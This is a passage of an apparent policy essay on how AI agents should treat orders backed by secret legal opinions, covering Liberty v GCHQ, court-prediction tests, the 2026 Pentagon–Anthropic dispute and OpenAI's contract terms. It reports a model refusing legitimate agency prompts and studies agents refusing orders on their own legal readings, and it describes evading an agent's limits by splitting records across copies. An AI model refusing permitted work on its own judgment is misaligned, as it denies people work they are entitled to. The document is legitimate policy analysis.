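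According to the Federation of American Scientists, one witness at a 2008 Senate hearing testified that the law's requirements "must be clear and discoverable", while another view was that "there is no such thing" as secret law. Taken literally, the second view also supports judging by public law alone. If a classified opinion is not law, it is only legal advice, and the agent has no legal duty to follow it.

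### Liberty v GCHQ

A British case shows that publicity can be a legal requirement as well as a moral one. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other campaign groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about covert surveillance by public bodies. They objected to how the British intelligence services, including the eavesdropping agency GCHQ, received communications that the US National Security Agency had intercepted under its Prism and Upstream programmes.

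In *Liberty/Privacy No 1* (2014), the British government would neither confirm nor deny most of the allegations, so the parties agreed on a set of assumed facts. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal spent five days in public considering whether the conduct would be lawful if those facts were true. The claimants did not have to prove that anyone had spied on them. The tribunal then held a closed hearing, without the claimants but with its own counsel, to examine internal rules that the government's barrister described as "below the waterline". After that hearing, the government agreed to publish some of those rules.

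The published rules were restrictive. The services could ask a foreign government for raw intercepts if a British interception warrant already covered the target's communications. Without a warrant, they could ask only if the request did not deliberately circumvent the British statute, and the minister had to decide personally. The government said it had never made a request without a warrant. The services had to apply the same internal safeguards to whatever they received as to material they had intercepted themselves.

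Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". In *Liberty & Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*, decided in February 2015, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal took this to mean that rules must control officials' discretion and that the public must have an adequate indication of what the rules are. The government argued that a regime does not become unlawful merely because it could have published more, and that people already knew some intelligence-sharing arrangements existed. The claimants answered that "none of their contents was made public". The tribunal sided with the claimants, finding that the arrangements had always met the first condition but had met the second only once the December 2014 judgment made disclosures about them public. It declared that the regime had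 contravened Articles 8 or 10 (Article 10 protects free expression) until then, and complied afterwards.

According to Bernal in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first complaint against the intelligence services the tribunal had upheld in fifteen years. But Simonsen (2015) calls it a "hollow victory" in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*. The government had to publish only a few paragraphs, and the sharing could continue.

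The ruling matters more for an AI agent than its remedy did for the claimants. Suppose GCHQ had used an agent in 2013, and an official had told it that secret safeguards made the sharing lawful. The safeguards existed, and the tribunal later found them adequate, but the agent would have been wrong about the law if it had accepted this, because the regime was unlawful while the safeguards were secret. Since secret safeguards could not make the sharing lawful, a secret permission would have had an even weaker claim to do so.

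American courts don't apply the European Convention, however, so an American agent could not cite Article 8. The tribunal also did not demand full publication. The government only had to confirm that rules existed, indicate their content and submit them to oversight. The American Constitution Society's *National Security Without Secret Laws* cites Britain, India and Israel as countries that face serious threats yet keep their national security legal policy open to the public. Liberty v GCHQ partly supports that comparison and partly undercuts it, because the British government did publish these rules, but only after the campaigners had gone to the tribunal.

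### The court-prediction test

An agent that judges by public law still needs a way to decide what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues lean toward having it predict how a court would rule rather than act on its own legal philosophy. The idea goes back to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described a legal duty as a prediction of what courts will do to someone who breaks it. Prediction can be a sensible method for someone who has to act before a court has ruled, even though many philosophers reject it as an account of what law is. It also means the agent's designers don't have to choose between reading statutes by their wording and reading them by their purpose, a choice raised in the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues, because the agent predicts how judges will read them.

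O'Keefe and colleagues only sketch the test. A working version might go like this:

1. The agent writes down what the order requires and the facts it depends on. Where facts are classified, it can do what the British tribunal did and assume them.
2. It gathers the public law on the question, including decisions that favour the government.
3. It picks the court whose ruling it will predict. For a federal statute this would normally be a federal appeals court or the Supreme Court.
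4. It supposes that this court hears both sides and decides whether the act is lawful. Whether anyone could actually bring the case is a separate matter.
5. It predicts the ruling from legal arguments alone. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid it to count on bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence, lying to the court or obtaining a pardon.
6. It compares the chance of losing with a threshold and refuses if the chance is higher.

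Judges already do something like the fifth step. When a federal court has to apply state law and the state's decisions are inconclusive, it predicts how the state's highest court would rule. This is called an "Erie guess", after a 1938 Supreme Court case. It would be improper for the federal court to base that guess on a rumour that the state court's swing judge takes bribes.

The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the court would find the act unlawful, *H* the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, and *R* the harm of refusing a lawful one. Refusing is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongful obedience is four times as bad, it falls to 20 per cent. Both harms are to the public, not penalties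 for the agent's principal.

An official's claim that a classified opinion exists should hardly change *p*. Suppose officials cite such an opinion for nine in ten doubtful orders that are lawful and nine in ten that are unlawful. The agent then learns nothing from the citation about whether its order is lawful. Selection also weakens the citation as evidence, because an official who wants the work done will mention an opinion that approves it and keep quiet about one that doesn't.

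This argument supports giving the claim little weight rather than none. If the agent could confirm that OLC had approved the order, the approval would be some evidence of legality, since OLC says it looks for the best reading of the law. The remaining argument for giving the claim no weight is that any weight rewards officials for obtaining secret opinions, which the people affected have no chance to answer. Relying only on public sources also lets any lawyer check the judgment, with or without a clearance.

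### Where the prediction runs out

Many legal questions about national security never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important practical limit of the test, and quote Morrison's remark that many rules binding the executive are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form". One example is whether the Libyan air campaign amounted to "hostilities". An agent could imagine a court deciding that question, but would have few comparable decisions to help it predict the result.

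Other questions are suitable for a court but lack a plaintiff who can prove an injury. In Clapper v. Amnesty International USA (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that allows the American government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. They believed it would capture their calls and emails with clients and sources. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. The surveillance was secret, so they could hardly have shown this. Prism and Upstream operate under the same law, and Amnesty got a hearing in London on the use of material from those programs without having to prove that its communications had been or would be intercepted.

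Even a plaintiff with standing may lose because of the state secrets doctrine, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. Donohue notes that the doctrine can suspend an entire case. More generally, people who don't know how the executive is using its powers cannot challenge that use, so official interpretations may go unopposed.

The fourth step of the test deals with only part of this problem. The agent can imagine a lawsuit without obstacles, but that doesn't supply the missing precedents. If courts have seldom ruled on the merits of secret surveillance, the agent will base its prediction on cases about police searches and business records, and no later decision will correct it if it is wrong. An honest agent's prediction would often fall near the middle of the range, where the result depends more on the choice of threshold than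 on the law.

When an agent cannot predict how courts would rule, it must rely on its own reading of the text, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it may then reach radically unorthodox conclusions. A model might decide, through impeccable reasoning, that a long-standing agency has no constitutional authority, and then refuse all work for it. A human official with the same theory would probably publish it and keep doing her job. Predicting courts normally restrains such theories, because the agent can see that no judge would accept them, but this restraint is weakest in secret areas of law, where the agent has no judges to predict.

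The result also depends on which court the agent predicts. If it predicts what the FISC would do after hearing only the government, secret approval becomes likely and the test turns into deference. If it predicts what an ordinary appeals court would do after hearing both sides, it may set aside an actual court's ruling. The ordinary court fits the test better, since judicial decisions get much of their authority from adversarial argument. But the agent's designers have to make that institutional choice, and Congress chose to send these applications to the FISC.

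### Refusing only manifestly unlawful orders

Most of these difficulties shrink if the agent refuses only manifestly unlawful orders, which a person of ordinary sense would know to be illegal without legal advice. This standard comes from military law. Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The defence therefore protects a soldier who obeys an order of doubtful legality, but not one who obeys an order to commit an obvious crime.

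The standard held up on appeal in the case of Lieutenant William Calley, who claimed that he was acting on orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. After a court-martial convicted him of murder, his lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only what a person of the "commonest understanding" would know. The appeal judges found that an order to kill unarmed captives would have failed either test.

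An agent needs a modified version of the rule. A soldier who knows that an order is illegal loses the defence even if nobody else would have realised it. If designers copied that part, an agent that had read every published case might "know" that a great many orders were illegal, and the narrow test would become the wide one again. Designers should keep only the question of whether an ordinary person would realise the order was illegal. They should assume that this person knows what the order requires but not that government lawyers have approved it. Someone told of that approval may start to doubt their own judgment, which is why the Detainee Treatment Act counts reliance on legal advice in an interrogator's favour.

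O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan use an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in Trump v. United States, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. The order would fail under any version. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, members of the team would have a legal duty to refuse. Anyone can see that the order is illegal without predicting a court's ruling.

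### Eight orders

The difference between the wide and narrow versions is easiest to see in particular orders. Several of the examples below appeared earlier.

| Order to the agent | What officials might keep secret | Could it make the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the killing of the president's election opponent | An opinion on presidential power | No |
| Forge a doctor's note so that a prisoner loses his medicine | An opinion on prison discipline | No |
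| Choose taxpayers for audit by their politics and leave no record | An opinion on control of the tax service | No |
| Search the phone records of millions | A ruling that all the records are "relevant" | Only on a contested reading |
| Plan air strikes after sixty days without a vote in Congress | An opinion that the campaign is not "hostilities" | Only on a contested reading |
| Monitor an American abroad in a way that a published executive order forbids | An opinion that the president has waived the order | Only on a contested reading |
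| Read one American's email | The evidence against her and a court order | Yes, if the facts are true |
| Help to aim a drone strike at a man overseas | Evidence that he is about to attack | Probably, if the facts are true |

No hidden opinion could plausibly excuse killing the election opponent, forging the note or choosing audits by politics, because the purpose of each order is itself illegal. A lawyer might still write one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Government in secret*, Senator Russ Feingold described a classified memorandum on torture, which the administration followed for nine months in 2003, as essentially a declaration that it could ignore laws passed by Congress. The agent therefore has to judge plausibility from public law, because a government lawyer's signature doesn't make an excuse plausible.

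The email and drone orders require some trust in officials under either version. An agent judging by public law can say what facts the law requires and ask a named official to state in writing that they exist. If the official lies, the agent will do something illegal, but investigators will have a record of the lie and someone to hold responsible. The drone order also shows that the categories overlap, since a secret opinion might stretch the word "imminent" to cover an attack that is months away. The agent should ask what the man is about to do and when, because an official who calls the threat "imminent" could be presenting a legal interpretation as a fact.

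An agent following the narrow version would refuse three of the eight orders. Under the wide version, it would refuse the same three and probably the search of the phone records. It might also refuse the air strikes and the waived executive order, depending on how far it trusts its own reading of the law, because courts seldom decide such questions. The total under the wide version is therefore between four and six. Under either version, the agent would not refuse the email or drone order if the official supplied the necessary facts.

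These shares depend on the choice of examples, and the kind of order matters more. Officials seldom need a secret opinion for something plainly lawful, and are unlikely to ask for one on forging a doctor's note. They ask when the text is doubtful and the programme is valuable, so secret law mostly concerns contested readings. In those cases the narrow version keeps almost none of the check, while the wide version keeps a good deal of it where there is enough court precedent to support a prediction. But the narrow version keeps nearly all of the check on the gravest abuses, such as orders to kill opponents or shoot demonstrators, which are the orders a would-be dictator most needs someone to obey.

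### The phone records under each version

Under the wide version, the answer depends on how a court would read the word "relevant" in the statute. The government has some good arguments. Courts have long read "relevant" generously, and in Smith v. Maryland (1979) the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. But the agent would find no public decision that treats almost everyone's records as relevant because a few of them might turn out to be relevant. It might estimate a 60 per cent chance that an appeals court would find the programme unlawful, and refuse. It would also refuse at 40 per cent if its designers thought wrongful obedience four times as bad as wrongful refusal. A federal appeals court later held, in ACLU v. Clapper (2015), that the statute did not authorise the programme.

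The prediction would have been right, but supporters of judging by public law alone have to accept that the refusal has a drawback. The official was citing a real court ruling, and from 2006 the agent would have been obstructing a programme that judges had approved, based on a prediction that no appeals court confirmed for nine years. If the prediction had been wrong, it could not have been corrected quickly, because the agent gives no weight to the only court that had ruled.

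The narrow agent would process the records because the order is not manifestly unlawful, and a deferential agent would process them too. They would act differently if an official later told them to search the same records for the sources of a journalist who had embarrassed the president, and said that a classified opinion allowed it. The deferential agent would ask who signed the opinion, while the narrow agent would refuse without asking.

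## The case for limits that do not depend on legality

The deferential agent and the public-law agent both consider whether an order is legal, but they differ in whose judgment they accept. In a third design, the makers name particular uses, such as mass surveillance of Americans, that the agent refuses whether or not they are lawful. The makers can also keep the agent out of some work entirely, for instance by never installing it on a weapon.

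One reason to want limits that do not depend on legality is that a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes is weak when the government decides in secret what is lawful. Officials can expand what they are allowed to do by writing a classified legal opinion, and the company that accepted the promise may never find out. The other reason is that some acts most people would call abuses are arguably legal even under the published law, because legislators wrote it when those acts were too expensive to be a threat. Both arguments featured in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

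### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusals

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses emails and declarations to recount the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

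That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new department platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add an any-lawful-use clause to every department contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

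In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February and gave a different reason for each limit. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, might one day be critical to national defence, but thought current AI was too unreliable to run them. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. Better models could remove the first objection but would make the second more pressing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but still wanted AI for "all lawful purposes".

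On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation is dated 3 March. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, had written the memorandum justifying it, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here".

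### Two courts, two statutes

The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the statute before her covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The department remained free to choose another vendor.

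The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. This statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's motives did not matter because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A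 Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while the California ruling blocks the wider ban.

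The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to law-following AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared losing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". A model trained to refuse illegal orders would also withhold such functions whenever its reading of the law differed from the department's. If motive is irrelevant, a supplier that restricted its model out of respect for the law would be no safer than one that did so out of conscience. The panel did not decide that question, and a later court could hold that no contract authorises an illegal task. But when officials rely on a hidden interpretation, they will say that the task is legal. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how far the ruling goes, and whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff to a war zone without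 protection would also be a risk.

### Anthropic's wording and OpenAI's

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, quotes the main clauses, and an update of 2 March quotes two more. The table compares them with Anthropic's earlier policy.

| Term | What the limit rests on | What a new classified opinion could do |
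|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | The meaning of "mass surveillance" | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | The meaning of "autonomous" | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI: use for "all lawful purposes" | The law | Permit new uses |
| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Law and department policy | Find that nothing requires human control |
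| OpenAI: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with listed laws | The listed laws, and the meaning of "unconstrained" and "private" | Loosen the constraints |
| OpenAI, 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws | The law and the user's intention | Narrow what counts as surveillance |
| OpenAI, 2 March: the department "understands" this to cover deliberate tracking, including with bought data | The user's intention and the department's understanding | Treat the tracking as incidental |

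OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give the date of the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons and cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but 1978 is part of the Act's name, and Congress has amended the Act many times since. "Applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law in force when the department uses the system. An unpublished clause may fix the date more firmly.

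Fixing the text of a law would not fix its meaning. A government lawyer who writes a secret opinion in 2028 will claim to explain what the statute has always meant, so the department could adopt the new reading and still say it was following the law as it stood in 2026. Fixing the law at signing might also preserve secret interpretations already in force that day, which OpenAI's lawyers may never have seen. The reference to Executive Order 12333, which restricts surveillance of Americans abroad, offers especially weak protection because OLC believes a president can waive an executive order without telling anyone.

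None of the published clauses names a person or body to interpret them, and Executive Order 14215 requires the department's lawyers to follow the attorney general's reading of the law. OpenAI could end the contract over a violation, but only if it learned of one. It is in a better position to notice a violation than Anthropic was, because it runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. Anthropic's wording was firmer, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the department's prompts or enforce its usage policy by technical means. Even a cleared OpenAI engineer who saw a model tracking Americans might not have access to the legal opinion that was supposed to allow it.

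The amendment of 2 March comes closest to a fixed limit because it names a practice, the use of bought data. But its qualifiers would still let an agency that gathers Americans' records while looking for a foreign suspect deny that it was deliberately monitoring any of those Americans. OpenAI says the department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services, but the two clauses OpenAI quotes do not include that assurance. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's muddled explanations that week raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

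The department accepted OpenAI's limit on bought data three days after it punished Anthropic for insisting on limits, so the subject of the limit can hardly have been its only objection. One possible explanation is Hegseth's complaint about vetoes. OpenAI's wording relies on the department's understanding of the limit, while Anthropic wanted a limit that did not. Another is retaliation, which Judge Lin found had occurred. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Hegseth's January order requires any company that sells AI to the department to accept the any-lawful-use clause, whatever else it negotiates.

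### Data the government can buy

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location history. Many phone apps also record location, and data brokers sell those records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The argument is that buying data doesn't force anyone to hand it over. A court might disagree, but it would need a plaintiff who could show that the agency had bought her records.

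Suppose an agency buys the location history of 50 million phones, with no names attached. It tells an AI agent to find where each phone is at night, match that address to property records, and list the clinics, churches and political meetings its owner visits. At an hour per phone, the job would take 25,000 human analysts a full year. The cost of that labour used to protect people whom the law did not. Amodei writes that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a complete picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

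A public-law agent would struggle with this order. It could argue from Carpenter that the purchase is an evasion, but it would find little precedent on bought data and might put the odds of a court agreeing at about even. The order is also not manifestly unlawful, because the agency bought data that private companies can buy too. The agent would probably do the work under the narrow version of the public-law view, and could easily do it under the wide one. A rule against compiling profiles of people who aren't suspected of anything would stop the agent, and it could apply that rule without knowing how the government reads Carpenter.

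The example also shows how the department and Anthropic could mean different things by "surveillance." OpenAI reports that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, while Amodei wrote that some of it is currently legal. Both could be sincere if the department uses the word only for what the law already forbids and Amodei uses it in its ordinary sense. Under the narrower definition, a promise to avoid unlawful surveillance would not protect the owners of those 50 million phones.

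The legal gap is more than an oversight, though supporters of fixed limits sometimes treat it as one. In 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. A company that forbids the practice in its contracts gives the bill's supporters some of what they failed to win from Congress. They may well be right about privacy, but their opponents can fairly ask why a supplier should decide the matter.

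### Limits trained into the model

A contract binds the customer but does not change the model. Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. It treats concealment as a sign that something may be wrong with a use of power. It also asks Claude to value checks and balances where no law requires them, since existing law may not have anticipated capable AI. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to engage in illegal activity, but it also lists mass surveillance, without reference to legality, among the harms they should never facilitate.

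Both documents therefore require more than lawfulness, and a classified opinion alone would satisfy neither. It is less clear how far they apply on a classified network, because Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The department used dedicated models called Claude Gov. Deciding what is "illegitimate" also takes far more judgment than deciding what is "mass surveillance of Americans". All intelligence work involves concealment, so an agent that treated every official secret as suspicious would be of little use to an intelligence agency.

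A model with trained limits also sometimes refuses requests it should accept. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude with restrictions that did not suit its work, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency considered the refusals malicious. In a war, people could die from a similar mistake before anyone corrected it.

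Keeping the model away from the work avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI's contract covers only cloud deployment, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. Even if a legal opinion permitted such a weapon, the model would still not be on the device. The same approach could keep a model out of a whole agency, as OpenAI's assurance about the National Security Agency is meant to do. But the agency would also lose the model's help with harmless work, such as translation, and may turn to a less careful supplier.

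### Nobody elected the company

The Trump administration's main reply concerns who has authority over the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the California ruling underrates the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president, but not Amodei, for forbidding too much or too little, and another chief executive might impose limits that Amodei's admirers would hate.

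The objection is strongest when the government has no other supplier. Companies are ordinarily free to refuse to sell for a particular use, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. But if only a handful of companies make models good enough for the work, and all of them adopt the same prohibition, they have in effect made a national policy. The objection also applies with more force to a company that approves uses one by one. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Still, any exception procedure run by the supplier would require the department to get the company's permission for individual uses. A rule with no exceptions avoids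 this problem, but it would also stop the agent from searching bought location data for a bomber who was still at large.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to moral principles out of a related concern for legitimacy. A company's usage policy isn't passed by a legislature, and the company can rewrite it or trade it away, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions. A secret interpretation of the law is little more legitimate, and people can at least read a published prohibition that protects them. Secrecy therefore weakens the case for preferring law, but it doesn't give companies the authority they lack.

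Congress could supply that authority by enacting the prohibitions itself. A statute barring federal agencies from using AI to compile profiles of Americans without individual suspicion would have the legitimacy that O'Keefe and colleagues want. But officials could interpret that statute in secret too, so its drafters would have to describe the forbidden act in plain factual terms and avoid words like "relevant" and "reasonable".

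Named prohibitions still need interpreting. An official could claim that watching 10,000 people is not "mass" surveillance, or that nobody is under surveillance until a human reads the file. A weapon might count as supervised because a soldier approves a target every five seconds. But an agent can often check a factual rule against its task. It can count the people in a database and ask whether anyone suspects them individually, whereas it cannot check a legal conclusion in an opinion it is not allowed to read. Officials could still lie about the facts, for example by calling the records test data, and an agent with no other information might believe them.

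### Refusing the phone records without deciding the law

An agent with a fixed rule against mass surveillance would refuse to process the phone records, because hardly any of the people in them are under suspicion. It would still refuse if the official replied that the FISC had approved the programme, even if it could confirm the approval. The agent would not need to predict how an appeals court might read "relevant", and it would have been as sure of its answer in 2006 as after the court ruled in 2015.

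Under OpenAI's published terms the result would be less certain. The official could point out that the surveillance court had found the programme lawful, and that the agency was deliberately tracking only the suspects. If the agency was the National Security Agency, the order would fall outside the agreement. Anthropic's old policy fits the case much better, but on a classified network the company would not have known about the order.

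The agent with the fixed rule is harder to defend if Congress debates the programme in public and passes a statute that expressly authorises it. The deferential agent and the public-law agent would then both process the records, but the fixed-rule agent would still refuse. It could no longer justify refusing by pointing to secret law, because it would be overruling a decision that voters could see and punish. Designers could avoid this by letting a specific, published statute lift the prohibition, but not letting a classified interpretation do so. Anyone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong under every statute would reject that compromise, but it answers much of the complaint that nobody elected the company.

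Neither form of the rule would help if the agency divided the records into 10,000 batches and gave each to a separate copy of the agent. Each copy would see a few hundred phone numbers and a short list of suspects, which would look like an ordinary investigation.

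## The case for showing the AI the classified opinion

An agent that has not read the classified opinion can trust the official, ignore the ruling or follow a fixed rule. It would need none of these approaches if it could read the opinion. On the access view, the agent waits until someone with the authority to share the opinion does so, then uses it to judge the order.

An agent on a classified network already handles secrets. An agency that lets a model search the phone records of millions of people has trusted it with those records and the names of the suspects. Both are at least as sensitive as a legal argument about the word "relevant". The official says that the agent has no access to the ruling, but someone decided to withhold it and could change that decision.

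Giving the agent the final opinion need not make government lawyers less frank with one another, because the agent doesn't need their drafts. Donohue values secrecy during deliberation because it lets people test unpopular ideas and change their minds without losing face. Once they have settled on an interpretation, she argues, secrecy no longer protects debate and instead hides the law.

Hearing an official mention an opinion hardly changes the agent's estimate of how a court would rule, but reading the opinion's arguments can. They may include a precedent the agent had missed, or a fact about the programme that brings it within the statute. Supporters of deference worry that an agent will block lawful work because it misunderstands it. Showing the agent the opinion addresses much of that worry, and also lets the agent notice when the argument is bad.

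### From the order to the record

The order first has to identify the opinion, by docket number for a FISC ruling or by date and author for an OLC memorandum. A statement that "the lawyers have cleared it" would not be enough. If OLC gave its advice by telephone, somebody would have to write it down before an agent could act on it.

Next, the system confirms that the opinion is genuine and still in force. The agent should fetch the text from a register kept by OLC or the court, not accept a file from the official who wants the work done. A digital signature would show that nobody had altered it. The register also has to record later changes, because an agent working from a saved copy might keep applying an opinion that had been withdrawn. Goitein cites Morrison's count, in which OLC later modified or repealed 5.63 per cent of its legal interpretations, and Jack Goldsmith withdrew two of the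 office's memos on torture after he became its head in 2003.

In the third step, the agent lists the facts that the legal opinion assumes when it finds an act lawful. OLC's opinion on Venezuela, for example, depended on what officials had told the office in briefings. The agent compares each assumption with its task: who the targets are, where they are, what data the work uses and when the permission ends. It can check some of this itself, for instance by counting the people in a database. For the rest, such as whether an informant is reliable, it needs written confirmation from a named official.

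The agent then compares the opinion's reasoning with public law. It should write down its own reading of the statute before it opens the opinion, so that it can see exactly where the two part. Goitein's account of dangerous opinions supplies a useful list of warning signs:

- The opinion concludes that a statute is unconstitutional, or would be in this case.
- It narrows a statute to avoid a conflict with the president's powers.
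- It claims that a later statute replaced an earlier one without saying so.
- It goes against the weight of the public case law, or has no public case behind it.

The first three come from a 2008 bill that would have required OLC to report such opinions to Congress. Goitein proposes the last as a more objective test than asking whether an interpretation is "aggressive". She points out that drafters rarely admit that an opinion conflicts with a statute. They conclude that the statute does not apply, or give its words an unusual meaning, so the agent has to look at what the opinion permits as well as how its drafters describe it.

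Last, the agent records the order, the version of the opinion, the facts it relied on, its finding and what it did. Copies go to the congressional intelligence committees and to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress.

If the opinion is missing, withdrawn or about something else, the agent gives it no weight and judges the order by public law. If the opinion covers the task but its arguments are weak, the designers have to decide how much weight to give it. The most natural choice is to keep the court-prediction test and its threshold, and to count the opinion's arguments on the government's side.

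| Step | What exists today | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The order cites an opinion | Officials can cite one, but often have only oral advice | A rule that the order must name a written opinion |
| The system confirms it | OLC indexes its opinions and can withdraw them | A complete register that an agent can search |
| The agent checks the facts | Government lawyers apply opinions to particular cases | The agent's own comparison, with written confirmations |
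| The agent checks the reasoning | AI models can read statutes and public cases | An agent's review of a classified opinion |
| The agent reports its finding | Inspectors general exist, and committees receive significant FISC opinions | Automatic reports, and access to every OLC opinion |

The last row has the widest gap. Dakota Rudesill writes in Just Security that Congress requires presidents to share the legal rationale for covert actions but has otherwise done nothing meaningful to expose the executive's secret law. POGO's *Justice Department's "Secret Law" Still Prevalent, Documents Show* reports that members of Congress who read OLC's memo on drone strikes in 2013 reportedly needed President Obama's personal authorisation. John Brennan, then Obama's nominee to run the CIA, told senators that it was "rather exceptional" for them to see such an opinion. A committee that cannot read the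 opinion would struggle to judge an agent's complaint about it.

### Rules written for human readers

Rudesill and Goitein designed their reforms for people, but both address the same problem, which is that too few readers see secret law to catch its mistakes. Rudesill, a legal scholar who has worked in all three branches of government and in the intelligence community, set out his rules in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2016) and restated them in Just Security. He does not think secret law is sinister in itself, because it can reflect officials' honest wish to set legal limits on operations they cannot discuss.

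His main institutional idea is a Secret Law Corps, a vetted group of non-partisan lawyers in all three branches with clearance to read every secret law. Under his principle of plural review, secret law would go through several stages of review in each branch, and Congress would see all of it. A secret interpretation would have to give way to the public understanding of a public law, there could be no secret criminal law, and secret laws would expire or become public after about four years. In a short brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), he suggests that the Justice Department post a notice whenever it issues a new secret opinion, so that citizens could ask Congress to review it.

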